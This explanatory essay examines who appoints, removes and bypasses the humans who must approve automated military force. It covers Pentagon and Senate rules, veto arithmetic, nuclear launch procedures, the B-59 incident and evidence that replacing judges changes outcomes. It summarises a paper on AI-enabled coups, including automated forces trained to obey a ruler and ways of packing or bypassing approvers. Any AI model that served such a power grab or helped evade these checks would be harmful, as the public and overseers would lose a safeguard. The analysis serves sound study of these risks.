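# Who staffs the approval loop over automated force

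## What is an approval loop over automated force, and why ask who staffs it?

An approval loop over automated force is the group of people whose consent a rule requires before an automated system may use force, or may select someone for surveillance or attack. Public debate about these loops mostly concerns whether a human takes part at all, and much less often who picks the people in the loop, how many there are, how long they stay and who can dismiss them. Political scientists and lawyers have long studied those questions in armies, courts and ruling parties, though seldom with automated weapons in mind.

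Suppose that software in an air operations centre compares drone footage with phone records and puts a truck on a list of proposed targets. Under the rules, nobody may strike the truck until the colonel on duty approves. The colonel watches the footage, doubts that the driver is a fighter, and declines, so the rule works that night. But whoever put that colonel on the duty roster can put a different one on it tomorrow. If the replacement was chosen because he or she never declines, the rule no longer protects anyone, even though a human still approves every strike.

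The colonel is an *approver*, a person whose refusal stops or delays the action. A lawyer whose advice the colonel may ignore is not an approver, however senior. The *appointer* is whoever chose the colonel, and the *ruler* is the person or small group at the top of the chain of command, elected or not. *Packing* is filling the roster with officers chosen because they will say yes to one side. In a *bypass*, the ruler leaves the roster alone and sends the strike to another force or office that does not need the colonel's consent.

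The word "independence" is ambiguous here. An approver is independent of the ruler if the ruler cannot reward or punish them, like a judge whom the government cannot sack. Approvers are statistically independent of each other if one person's answer does not help predict another's. Five colonels who trained at the same school and read the same screen could be independent of the ruler and still all make the same mistake.

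### In the loop and on the loop

The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies weapons by how much human involvement they require. An in-the-loop system works only with human action. The simplest example is a pistol, which fires when someone pulls the trigger. An on-the-loop system does part of the work by itself while a person watches and can step in. An out-of-the-loop system selects and engages targets without further human involvement once someone switches it on.

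In practice, the boundary between "on" and "out of" the loop is a matter of degree. A commander can switch a sentry gun on and off, but while it is on, it selects its own targets. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome interceptors may also allow for human control, but people react far more slowly than either system. One bill before the US Congress includes operator-supervised weapons in its definition of autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the lack of an agreed definition.

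The difference matters for staffing because a frightened or distracted officer who does nothing blocks the strike when in the loop but lets it go ahead when on the loop. So a supervisor on the loop counts as an approver only where there is time to stop the weapon and the supervisor is willing to act. Time may be short even for people who are formally in the loop. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. If the witnesses are right, choosing approvers carefully achieves little unless the rule also gives them time to think.

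### Clearing a weapon and clearing a strike

American practice involves two kinds of approval, given by different people. Senior officials approve a type of weapon for development and use. Operators and commanders later approve individual strikes.

The rule for weapon types is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed in November 2012 and the department revised in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Its chief requirement is that senior officials review weapons with enough autonomy to trigger it, once before development and again before deployment. Under the 2023 version, three officials make the decision at each stage. The under secretary for policy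 and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before deployment.

The president nominates all the officials in this very small group, and the Senate confirms them. The under secretaries then serve for as long as the president wants them. The directive also lets the deputy secretary, another presidential nominee, waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. The review may hardly have been used, so it is hard to judge how it has worked. After the revision, Breaking Defense quoted an official statement implying that either no proposed weapon had yet met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver.

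The authority to approve a strike passes down the chain of command. The president and the defence secretary give it to the commander of a region or mission, who delegates some of it to subordinates. An officer who holds that authority then approves or rejects the strike. The president nominates generals and admirals, subject to Senate consent. For colonels and below, each armed service handles its own promotions and assignments, and a unit's commander usually decides which operator sits at which console. Military lawyers come from each service's legal corps and review many strikes. They generally advise while the commander decides, so a lawyer is an approver only where a rule requires the lawyer's signature.

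A president who wants a compliant weapons review therefore needs three agreeable people, or one agreeable deputy secretary. Thousands of officers might at some point approve a strike, and most of them owe their posts to a career system that no president controls in detail. A president can still get compliant strike approvals by deciding which few officers hold the authority for the strikes that matter.

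### What the Senate's 2026 text requires

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase "appropriate levels" comes from Directive 3000.09, which has never clearly defined it. The committee tries to make it more specific by requiring that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control, that they receive adequate monitoring data, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. Much of this follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, along with substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's proposed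 *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

The Association's account identifies the people who exercise the judgment only as "personnel" and "commanders and operators". It describes no rule about how many of them must agree, who selects them, or what protects one who declines. The closest the bill comes to a rule on tenure is a separate section, listed in the contents of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on notifying Congress when certain generals and admirals are relieved or leave early. Notifying Congress of a dismissal may embarrass a president, but it does not keep the officer in the post.

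Two other provisions bear on staffing indirectly. The committee would write the directive's review process into statute, so the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. The committee would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The human in that loop is already the US president, who alone can order nuclear use, and the ban would not add a second person.

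None of this is law. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. A July 14 motion to bring the Senate version to the floor had failed, with 50 votes for and 46 against, because it needed 60. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026), Democrats blocked it because of the war with Iran, so the vote is poor evidence of what senators think about autonomous weapons. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the committee's draft in mid-October, and no report of final passage had appeared by early December.

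The directive is also due for revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that a presidential memorandum on June 5 ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the secretary a week later, worried that a quick revision might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The deadline fell in early September. Three months later, there was still no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest known.

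### Why the remaining human posts might matter more

Armies have always had people who could refuse, and few governments wrote detailed rules about staffing each decision to fire. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a reason to worry about that staffing now. They start by arguing that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and a workforce to keep the economy going, and that needing so many people's cooperation spreads power through society.

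Soldiers' ability to refuse orders may never have been a strong check. A soldier who refuses alone can expect punishment, and soldiers who would refuse together may never learn that others agree. The three authors note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Rulers have therefore needed some people's cooperation, but often far fewer than the whole army. This weakens the premise, though even a few battalions include many people who had to go along.

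The argument's next premise is that sufficiently advanced AI would make it feasible to replace those people with machines. No army has replaced its soldiers, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI far beyond what then existed and that full automation "won't happen overnight". AI has advanced quickly since, but drones still need people to build, arm and repair them, and any of those people can stop work. The argument about approvers, though, doesn't require full replacement. If one operator with good software can run strikes that used to occupy a squadron, most of the people who might have balked at a particular strike are no longer involved in it, even if the army as a whole stays large.

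Automated forces would not necessarily be loyal to the ruler. The Forethought paper allows that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal by default, and that there will be pressure to make them obey the law. One could argue that software built to refuse unlawful orders would be a more reliable check than a conscript with a family to protect, in which case human approvers would matter less. The paper counters that heads of state would like obedient systems and have the authority to push for them. In one of its scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The scenario is plausible but weak evidence, since nobody has yet seen a government make that choice about a robot army.

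The step from there to staffing is an inference. If machines do what thousands of people once did, the remaining power to refuse belongs to the few people whose approval is still required. The same paper recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A few unprotected posts are a poor substitute for the reluctance of an army, because a ruler who can automate the soldiers can also automate the approvers, replace them with loyalists or bypass them. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), which will have posts to fill and so create new opportunities to do this. A president can dismiss three officials in an afternoon, whereas replacing the officers of a whole army takes years, so it is important to examine how people get and lose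 these posts.

### Unauthorised use and refusal of an authorised order

Approvers can protect against two dangers, and a rule that works against one may be useless against the other. The first is *unauthorised use*, which is force that the ruler did not order, such as when a rogue officer fires a missile or an intruder takes control of a drone. The second comes from the ruler's own orders, and an approver protects against it by saying no, which is *refusal of an authorised order*. "Authorised" here means only that the ruler gave the order, which may still be illegal.

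If a missile battery cannot fire unless two officers consent, either officer can stop the launch when the other turns rogue, and the government will want both to be as loyal as possible. But if the ruler orders the battery to fire on a crowd of protesters, two loyal officers will both consent, so requiring a second officer makes no difference. Choosing officers for their loyalty to the ruler therefore strengthens the check on rogue officers but weakens the check on the ruler. A government can truthfully report that it has added approvers, screened them and made its weapons safer from misuse, even though the ruler faces less resistance than before.

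Most of the safeguards in the Senate committee's text are suited to unauthorised use and malfunction. An off switch will stop a drone that has gone astray almost regardless of who holds it, because nobody in the chain of command wants that to happen. When the ruler gives the order, the switch helps only if the person holding it is willing to disobey. That depends on who chose them and what would happen to them afterwards, and a technical requirement doesn't determine either.

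Making refusal easier has a drawback, which is greatest where the ruler is elected. Voters choose a government partly so that it can direct the armed forces, and an officer who blocks its lawful orders exercises a power that no voter gave. Rules that protect an officer who refuses to fire on a crowd will, to some extent, also protect a commander who refuses an authorised order to intercept an incoming missile.

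## How many people must agree, and when do their vetoes count separately?

Suppose a ruler orders a drone strike on a crowd of protesters, and the rules give five officers a say. Each officer has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often officers refuse such orders, so the 20% is invented, but it is good enough for comparing rules.

If all five must consent, the strike goes ahead with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the officers block it 67% of the time. If a majority decides, at least three must refuse to block it, which happens 5.8% of the time. If one consent is enough and the ruler's staff may ask each officer in turn, the strike fails only when all five refuse, with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%. One officer deciding alone would have blocked it 20% of the time. Adding four colleagues more than triples the chance of blocking the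 strike when everyone must agree, but lowers it under the other two rules.

The chance that approvers block the abusive order changes with their number as follows:

| Approvers | All must consent | Majority decides | Any one consent is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 87% | 2.0% | 0.00005% |

A rule that any one consent is enough can arise by accident, though few governments would write one down. If several colonels hold the same authority to approve strikes, staff who get a no from the night-shift colonel can try again with the day shift. Each additional colonel improves their chances of getting approval. A government can prevent this by making the first refusal final, or by assigning each request to one colonel (perhaps by lot) before anyone knows how that colonel will answer. The chance of a block then returns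 to 20%, however many colonels are on the roster.

### When one person picks all five

The 67% figure assumes that the officers decide independently. Suppose instead that one person appoints all five. There is a 20% chance that this person wants people with a conscience and picks five refusers, and an 80% chance that they pick five loyalists. Each officer still has a 20% chance of refusing, but all five now give the same answer, so the chance of a block is 20% under every rule in the table. It would still be 20% with fifty officers.

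Even that is optimistic if the ruler who wants the strike fills the seats, because the ruler would pick loyalists nearly every time and the chance of a block would fall towards zero. If two appointers with separate views each filled some of the seats, and everyone had to consent, the chance would rise to 36%, because either group could stop the strike. The chance would be the same whether the second appointer filled one seat or three.

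Real officers probably fall somewhere between always answering alike and deciding independently. If the two cases are equally likely, requiring all five officers to consent blocks the strike 44% of the time, about as often as requiring consent from two and a half independent officers. Even officers appointed by different people could answer alike if they fear the same general.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a result on a closely related problem, now called the jury theorem. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. That chance approaches zero if each juror is more likely to be wrong. The values in the table's majority column shrink because each officer refuses an abusive order only 20% of the time, and so is wrong 80% of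 the time. If each officer had a 60% chance of refusing, a majority of five would block the strike 68% of the time.

Krishna Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) extends the theorem to jurors whose votes are correlated. It shows that a majority can still do better than a single juror, provided that the average correlation between votes stays below a certain limit. With perfect correlation the advantage disappears, as it does with the five officers who share an appointer. Correlation also makes a block less likely under a rule that needs only a single dissenter. But when few officers would refuse, it helps a majority rule, raising the chance of a block from 5.8% to 20%, because officers who all refuse together can't be outvoted.

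The model also keeps each officer's chance of refusing at 20% as colleagues join, but in practice that chance might change. An officer who knows that four others will check the order may look at it less carefully, or may not want to be the only one who says no. If having four colleagues cut each officer's chance of refusing to 5%, five officers who all had to consent would block the strike 23% of the time, barely more than the 20% for one officer alone. On the other hand, one officer's refusal might give others the courage to refuse.

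### Two keys and two votes

The best-known consent rule for weapons is the two-person rule, under which nobody may carry out certain tasks with nuclear weapons alone. American crews in charge of the silo-based Minuteman III missiles follow a double version of it. Two officers share each launch control centre. Officers told Wiese, for the US Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, that the crew first enables the missile with a code, a step one of them compared to cocking a pistol. Both crew members must then turn their key and switches at the same moment, which sends a "launch vote" to the missile.

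The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes an older launch centre where the launch switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The two officers together cast one vote, and a launch required a second vote from another launch centre or an airborne command post. According to the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a crew can send its vote to any number of missiles in its squadron, so the second crew need not be in the nearest launch centre.

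A crew can also try to inhibit a launch by stopping missiles from acting on another crew's vote. This veto is limited. Wiese reports that several centres together can override a centre that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The Air Force wants to prevent unauthorised use, which it calls "nuclear surety", and to be able to launch on the president's order whatever the obstacles, which it calls "positive control". A crew member who refuses the president's order counts as one of those obstacles, and personnel screening is meant to remove people likely to refuse as well as people who might launch on their own.

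The same arithmetic shows how well the system separates the two aims. A Minuteman squadron has five launch centres and so ten officers on duty. Suppose one officer in a hundred would join a launch that nobody had ordered, and that they decide independently. The chance that two complete crews would do so is about one in ten million, even before counting their need for launch codes. Now suppose the president gives an abusive order, each officer has a 20% chance of refusing it, and any two willing crews can always launch. The officers would block the order only 6% of the time. If the squadron had just two centres and needed both, they would block it 59% of the time, because the president would have no other crews to ask.

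The numbers are again invented, and real crews train together, so they are unlikely to decide independently. But the direction of the effect comes from the design. In case all the crews in a missile field are compromised, the missiles can also accept launch commands by radio from an Air Force aircraft. People aboard the aircraft still have to act, but the crews underground no longer take part in the decision.

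### The third officer on submarine B-59

The most famous story about a veto over a nuclear weapon comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On October 1, 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On October 27, American warships hunting one of them, B-59, dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The temperature inside was above 45°C, men fainted from the bad air, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. In the popular version, Savitsky and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, believed war had begun and wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo, but all three senior officers had to consent, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

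Arkhipov was chief of staff of the four submarines' brigade. Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on B-59, says in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* that headquarters officers were travelling on the boats. The historian Sherwin writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* that Arkhipov was on B-59 by chance. In one common account, the captain and the political officer could authorise a launch on the other boats, and B-59 needed a third consent only because such a senior officer was aboard. In National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016), the other boats needed three consents too. If the first account is right, nobody designed the extra veto. In the model, it would have raised the chance of a refusal from 36% to 49%.

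It isn't clear that any rule of three existed. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, remembered that before the captains left, a vice-admiral told them to use the nuclear torpedo if an attack made a hole in the hull, above or below the water, or if Moscow ordered it. The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms* quotes him. The National Security Archive (2012), a private research organisation that publishes declassified documents, also describes oral instructions to fire if an attack pierced the hull. Neither source mentions a second officer's consent.

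On a third submarine, B-130, the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo told the captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters, according to a book that Burr and Blanton (2002) summarise in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The captain had wanted to impress the political officer when he ordered the torpedoes prepared, and he then told subordinates that he did not intend to use the nuclear one.

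Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the National Security Archive's Russian programmes, said in a news report that the Archive reposted that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. But Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear weapons, describes the requirement as a promise the three officers made to each other in case they could not reach their superiors. A captain can break such a promise more easily than a regulation. None of these accounts quotes a written rule.

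The vote is even more doubtful. Orlov recalled that Savitsky flew into a rage and ordered the torpedo made ready, then calmed down and decided to surface after "consulting with" Arkhipov and Maslennikov. Orlov mentions no vote and does not say Maslennikov wanted to fire. Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly* has one of the most detailed accounts of the incident, and Arms Control Wonk's review of it, *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, notes that Plokhy does not confirm the vote either.

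Ketov placed the most dangerous moment later, after B-59 had surfaced. In an interview that the National Security Archive (2022) summarises, he said that American aircraft and searchlights convinced Savitsky that the boat was under attack. Savitsky called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. Ketov said that the order never reached the torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko. But in Plokhy's account, as Peace News relays it, Leonenko remembered Savitsky getting down to the control room and ordering the torpedo prepared, and Arkhipov shouting down to stop.

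Ketov was on another submarine that night, and none of the crewmen whose memories support the story witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997), he mentioned neither an order to use the nuclear torpedo nor any part in stopping one. He said the searchlights had blinded the captain, who "physically could not give any orders". Arkhipov was angry at press reports about the incident, which he saw as an attack on the Soviet navy's leaders, so he had a motive to play it down.

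According to Burr and Blanton, the other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given the order Orlov described. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* calls the evidence contradictory oral history and quotes a historian who thought the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions "exceedingly small". The historian Sergey Radchenko noted in 2024 that documents the Russian defence ministry declassified in 2022 do not mention the incident. This omission is only weak evidence against Orlov's account, because the commanders may have kept the incident out of their reports. Their draft report from December 1962 omits it, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that they meant to hide it.

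Savitsky, exhausted and frightened, probably at least talked about using the torpedo, since several men who were aboard remembered it, though they spoke decades later. Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. The two-to-one vote has much less support. B-59 is therefore better evidence that a respected colleague can talk a commander out of a mistake than that a formal veto stopped a launch.

The officers' errors were likely to be correlated, because they had spent days in the same heat, hearing the same explosions and missing the same news from Moscow. If Ketov and Leonenko are right, Arkhipov judged the situation differently because he could see an American signal lamp when the captain, Savitsky, could not. A third officer beside Savitsky in the control room might have added a vote without adding any new information.

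Moscow had not ordered a launch, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was trying to end the crisis. By holding Savitsky back, Arkhipov was probably doing what Khrushchev would have wanted. Nobody knows what Arkhipov would have done if the order to fire had come from Moscow.

### What wrongful refusals cost

Approvers can also stop lawful orders, such as one to intercept an incoming missile. Suppose five officers each have an independent 2% chance of wrongly refusing that order because they misread a screen, misunderstand the law or panic. If all five must consent, the chance that they block the order is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, compared with 2% for one officer. If a majority decides, the chance is 0.008%. If one consent is enough, they almost never block it.

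How much this matters depends on how common abusive orders are. If ten of a thousand orders are abusive, one officer would stop two of them and wrongly refuse about 20 of the other 990. Five officers who must all agree would stop nearly seven and wrongly refuse about 95. The four extra officers would prevent about five more abuses but add about 75 wrongful refusals, or roughly 16 for each additional abuse prevented. That may be acceptable if a refusal only delays a strike by an hour for a second look, especially when the alternative is firing on a crowd. It could be intolerable if the refused orders are attempts to intercept missiles.

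Requiring more people to agree has a further drawback for nuclear forces, because a country that wants to deter an attack needs its enemies to believe that it would retaliate. One of the officers Wiese interviewed justified the system's reliability partly by the need to "deter our adversaries". Requiring all five crews in a squadron to agree would make it much easier to stop a president's abusive order, but it would also let an enemy hope that one crew would fail to act or could be bribed not to.

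When officers' answers are correlated, the panel wrongly refuses fewer lawful orders, but it also blocks fewer unlawful ones. If the five officers always answer alike, they wrongly refuse the lawful order 2% of the time, just as one officer would. A ruler who fills all the seats with similar people therefore gets a panel that looks like a strong safeguard but interferes with the ruler's orders no more than a single approver would, apart from the time it takes to ask everyone.

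Better approvers would ease the trade-off more than additional ones. With five independent officers who each had a 60% chance of refusing an abusive order and a 2% chance of refusing a lawful one, a majority rule would block 68% of abusive orders and only 0.008% of lawful ones. Unanimity among the original five gives about as much protection but blocks more than a thousand times as many lawful orders. But a majority rule is easier for a ruler to defeat, because three loyalists among the five are enough to approve a strike, whereas under unanimity a single refuser can still stop it.

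## Does changing the approver change the decision?

If training and written rules made every colonel decide alike, a ruler would gain nothing by replacing one approver with another. Comparing two approvers' records can't show whether they decide alike, because one may have faced harder cases. The best evidence comes from jobs in which cases reach people almost at random, so that lasting differences between their decisions probably come from the people themselves. Researchers have studied police officers and judges this way, but none of these studies concerns automated force.

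### Chicago officers on the same beat

An officer who patrols a violent district at night will make more arrests than one who patrols a quiet district by day, whatever their attitudes. In *The role of officer race and gender in police-civilian interactions in Chicago*, Ba, Knox and colleagues (2021) therefore compared only officers who shared the same patrol area, month, day of the week and shift time. Their data covered 2.9 million shifts by nearly 7,000 officers from 2012 to 2015. The police department set officers' rotating days off late in the previous year, so officers could not easily avoid a bad night, and chance partly determined who worked on a given date.

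Per 100 shifts, Black officers made 15 fewer stops (29% of white officers' average), made 1.9 fewer arrests (21%) and used force 0.1 fewer times (32%) than white officers in the same circumstances. Hispanic officers made 6% fewer stops and 5% fewer arrests than white officers, and used force 12% less often. Women made 7% fewer arrests than men and used force 28% less often. The differences between Black and white officers were largest where officers had the most choice. Black officers made 31% fewer stops for "suspicious behavior", but their enforcement against violent crime was only slightly lower.

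The comparison doesn't show that race or sex caused the differences, since the groups also differ in other ways. The records also don't show what civilians were doing, so white officers may have stopped people without good reason, or Black officers may have let more minor offences pass. Science News' *Black, Hispanic and female police use force less often* quotes the criminologist Robin Engel, who added that civilians may react differently to different officers and that the results might not hold outside Chicago. For staffing, though, the cause matters less than the size of the gap. A commander could have changed the number of stops by choosing which officers to send out, without changing any rule.

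Political party made much less difference. For *Political Diversity in U.S. Police Agencies*, a larger team that included the same four researchers matched police rosters with voter files. Officers in most cities leaned more Republican than the residents. The team then compared Democratic and Republican officers facing similar circumstances in Chicago and Houston, and found minimal differences in behaviour. A mayor who hired patrol officers by party registration would therefore have changed little about how they behaved. But party registration is a crude guide to how someone will act, and an appointer who can see a candidate's past decisions has a better one.

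### One judge from the other party

Judges are a closer parallel to approvers, because they say yes or no to what someone else wants to do. US federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three judges. Each court assigns its panels more or less at random, though Adam Chilton and Marin Levy found signs that the assignment was not always random. A panel decides by majority, so two judges who agree can outvote the third.

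Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, tested whether they do. They studied decisions from 1991 to 1995 by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that applied the Chevron doctrine. The Supreme Court abandoned this doctrine in 2024, but at the time it told judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It could therefore require Republican appointees to uphold a strict environmental rule, or Democratic appointees to uphold a lenient one. Cross and Tiller used the party of the president who had appointed each judge as a measure of the judge's politics, and counted how often panels accepted the agency's reading:

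| | All three judges from one party | Two from one party, one from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine suited the majority's politics | 71% (10 of 14) | 84% (37 of 44) |
| Doctrine cut against the majority's politics | 33% (7 of 21) | 62% (47 of 76) |

When the doctrine conflicted with the majority's politics, having one judge from the other party on a three-judge panel nearly doubled the chance that the panel followed the doctrine. That judge could not outvote the other two, so he or she must have influenced them in some other way.

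Cross and Tiller's explanation is that the third judge acts as a "whistleblower", who can write a dissent showing that the majority has bent the law. They doubted that the majority was mainly afraid of being reversed by a higher court, and thought it more likely that a colleague who disagreed made the other two judges notice their own bias. The Supreme Court reviews very few cases and was fairly conservative at the time, so Republican majorities had little to fear from it when they ruled for conservatives, yet they often upheld liberal policies. Cross and Tiller also checked whether a single moderate Republican was behind the result, and found that no Republican judge had sat on even half of the panels in question.

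The result depends on only 21 decisions by one-party panels. In a regression covering all the cases, the effect of a one-party panel fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cross and Tiller also counted judges as disobeying the doctrine whenever they rejected the agency's reading, although the doctrine let them reject a reading that contradicted a clear law.

Later research confirmed that judges vote differently depending on who sits with them, but did not settle why. Pauline Kim, a law professor, found no evidence that judges were trying to avoid Supreme Court review and argued that they respond to the views of the other judges on their own appeals court, who can rehear a case together. Linkous and Tiller, in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, replied that Kim was wrong to reject the whistleblower theory and had neglected the role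 of legal doctrine. The effect also varies by subject. Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin compared male and female judges in 13 areas of law and found consistent differences only in sex discrimination cases. In those cases, men were about ten percentage points less likely than women to side with the person alleging discrimination, but they were more likely to do so when a woman sat on the panel.

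If the whistleblower theory is right, a single approver with different loyalties could restrain a panel without holding a veto, which is one argument for giving the opposition a seat. But unlike an appeals judge, who can cite published doctrine and publish a dissent, an officer who objects to a secret strike may have no clear rule to cite and nobody outside the panel to tell.

### Replacing the immigration judges

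US immigration judges decide whether people may stay in the country, often by granting or refusing asylum. The outcome has long depended heavily on which judge hears the case. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and 88% with another in the same building.

The law requires these judges to exercise independent judgment, but they work for the Justice Department, which can dismiss them. After President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the department dismissed judges on an unprecedented scale. TRAC, a nonpartisan data research group, found in *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) that 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to 38% of the number employed at the end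 of fiscal 2024. Under President Joe Biden, about 5% left each year. By 2026, most of the judges deciding asylum cases had joined since Trump returned to office. The Washington Post (2026) found that two-thirds of the new judges listed no immigration law experience in their official biographies, whereas many earlier recruits had some.

The New York Times' April 2026 investigation, *Immigration judges are purged as Trump speeds deportations*, compared how often immigration judges granted asylum during Trump's second term. Judges who were later dismissed granted 46% of applications, those who kept their jobs granted 15%, and Trump's new appointees granted about 6%. More than half of the dismissed judges had once represented immigrants as lawyers.

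The government defends the changes as a correction. The White House's *Era of Amnesty Is Over* (2026) describes the replaced judges as activists who delayed deportations and granted asylum far too often, and their successors as professionals committed to enforcing the law. The office that runs the courts told WBUR (2026) that it must act when a judge shows systematic bias. The office also had a backlog of more than three million cases, which began to shrink in 2025 for the first time in at least two decades. Biden's administration had also dismissed at least six judges appointed under Trump. The White House contrasts a current asylum grant rate of 7% with more than 50% under Biden, but according to TRAC, the rate had already fallen to 32% by the end of Biden's term.

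Nobody can tell from grant rates alone which judges applied the law correctly. But if the White House is right that the old judges were too lenient, then the choice of judge still affected the outcome.

By June 2026 the grant rate was 5.5%, about 26 percentage points below its level when Biden left office. A rough calculation suggests that replacing judges could directly account for only part of that fall. The dismissed judges granted asylum 40 points more often than the new ones. If the Justice Department replaced 100 of 750 judges and all had equal caseloads, the overall rate would fall by about five points. Replacing all 279 judges who left would lower it by about 15 points if they had all granted asylum as often as the dismissed ones, which is unlikely. Both estimates are probably too high, because many new judges started after the rules had become stricter, so some of the 40-point gap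 comes from the rules.

Much of the fall must therefore have another cause. Judges may have faced weaker claims. A large decline remained after New York Times reporters adjusted for applicants' nationality, date of entry and detention, although the strength of each claim is hard to measure. The rules also changed. The Board of Immigration Appeals, whose interpretations bind the judges, limited release on bond and made it harder to justify granting asylum, according to New York Focus' *Trump Administration Fires Two More New York City Immigration Judges* (2026).

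Judges who stayed also decided differently. TRAC followed 130 judges who heard asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points more. Replacing judges can't explain those increases. Some of the change probably came before Trump returned to office, when grant rates were already falling.

Some of the change may have come from judges' fear of losing their jobs. In a June 2025 memo, the acting head of the immigration courts warned of discipline for judges who favoured one side, and more than two dozen judges told The New York Times that they felt pressure to order deportations or be dismissed. The Justice Department replied that the memo did not tell judges to rule for either party. If the judges are right, dismissing one judge also changes how the remaining judges decide, which the rough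 calculation leaves out. The available data can't separate that effect from the effect of the new rules. Denying more claims may not have protected judges' jobs, since both of the New York judges whose dismissals New York Focus reported had denied more claims in 2025 than before.

### Military lawyers on the bench

The closest parallel to a military approver is the use of military lawyers as temporary immigration judges. The administration had authorised 600 by September 2025, according to Medill on the Hill's *Mass firing of immigration court judges exacerbate court backlogs* (2025), but only about 30 were serving by December. They ordered removal in 78% of cases, compared with 63% for all other judges, according to Associated Press figures in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported Justice Department fired 20 immigration judges*. With so few lawyers, differences in the courts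 and cases they were assigned could explain part of the gap.

One of them, Christopher Day, an Army Reserve lieutenant colonel, began hearing cases in Virginia in late October 2025. Day finished 11 cases in November and allowed the migrant to stay in six. The Justice Department dismissed Day around December 2. Goodman (2025), in *Military lawyer swiftly fired after defying Trump deportation push*, could not establish why, and the department declined to discuss it. Day later wrote to Congress that the courts' director had told new judges during training that almost 100 judges had lost their jobs and that the department was watching new ones closely. The department did not comment on that account.

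Critics argue that the assignments weaken due process and may break the law that restricts the use of troops in civilian law enforcement. The American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch sued for records of the programme in July 2026 (Betancourt, 2026, *ACLU of Mass. sues feds over records on military personnel*). The numbers are too small to show how military lawyers would behave as a group, but Day's case shows that an officer may decide against the apparent wishes of the government that chose them, and may not keep the post for long afterwards.

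### How much room do law and training leave?

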